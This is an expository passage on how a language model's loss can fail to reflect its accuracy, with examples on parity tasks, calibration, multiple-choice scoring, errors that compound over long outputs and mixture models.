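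Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*) found a case where lower loss went with lower accuracy. They trained a small Transformer to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the length used in training (up to 16 bits), the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits it was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

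Correcting a model's confidence partly solves this problem. If the second model in the example lowered its confidence to 0.8, its loss would fall to 0.72 bits, below the 0.88 bits that the first could reach at its best confidence of 0.7. The decoder can apply the same correction, so it is a legitimate part of the code. But somebody has to choose the correction, and a value that suits familiar text may be wrong for unfamiliar text.

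Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem because they depend only on which option is most probable. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes autoregressive models whose benchmark scores kept improving after their loss on held-out text had begun to rise. If the loss on a correct answer goes from 6 bits to 8 and the loss on the best wrong answer goes from 7 bits to 12, the code for the correct answer gets longer, but the model is more likely to choose it.

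### Long outputs

A single decisive error can barely change the average loss, since 10 extra bits in a text of 10,000 tokens add only 0.001 bits per token. Veličković and colleagues prove a stronger result for a wide class of Transformers that always output their most probable token. If such a model copies an endless string of bits with near certainty, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly, and its average loss on them approaches zero as they get longer. In tests, a small Transformer and Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, became less able to copy a row of zeros ending in a one as the row grew, even though their average loss on it approached that on a row of zeros alone.

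Errors also build up when a model samples its own output. If each token is wrong with probability at most $\gamma$, the probability of any error in $N$ tokens is at most $N\gamma$. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 would copy 1,000 tokens without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts. With a probability of 0.9999, it would succeed 90% of the time. The difference in loss is about 0.014 bits per token, which would be hard to notice in an average over ordinary text.

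Most writing doesn't have to match a reference text exactly, and a model may recover from a mistake. The loss doesn't measure whether it does, because under teacher forcing the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

Veličković and colleagues also cite Theis and colleagues, who showed in 2015 that a model can have a good loss and still generate poor samples. For example, a mixture could give a good language model a weight of 0.01 and a generator of random letters a weight of 0.99. The bound on mixtures limits the increase in code length for any text to 6.64 bits, or 0.2% of a text that takes the good model 3,700 bits, yet 99 of every 100 texts that the mixture writes from scratch are gibberish. This is less of a problem when the model continues a prompt. After a page of real text, the random generator has predicted so badly that its weight is almost zero, and the mixture writes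 as well as the good model.

All of these tests measure a model working alone. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) proposes measuring a whole system, including its tools, search and checking programs, by the extra bits it needs to produce a result that an observer would accept. A calculator available to both encoder and decoder would remove the 10 bits for "408" even if the model couldn't multiply.
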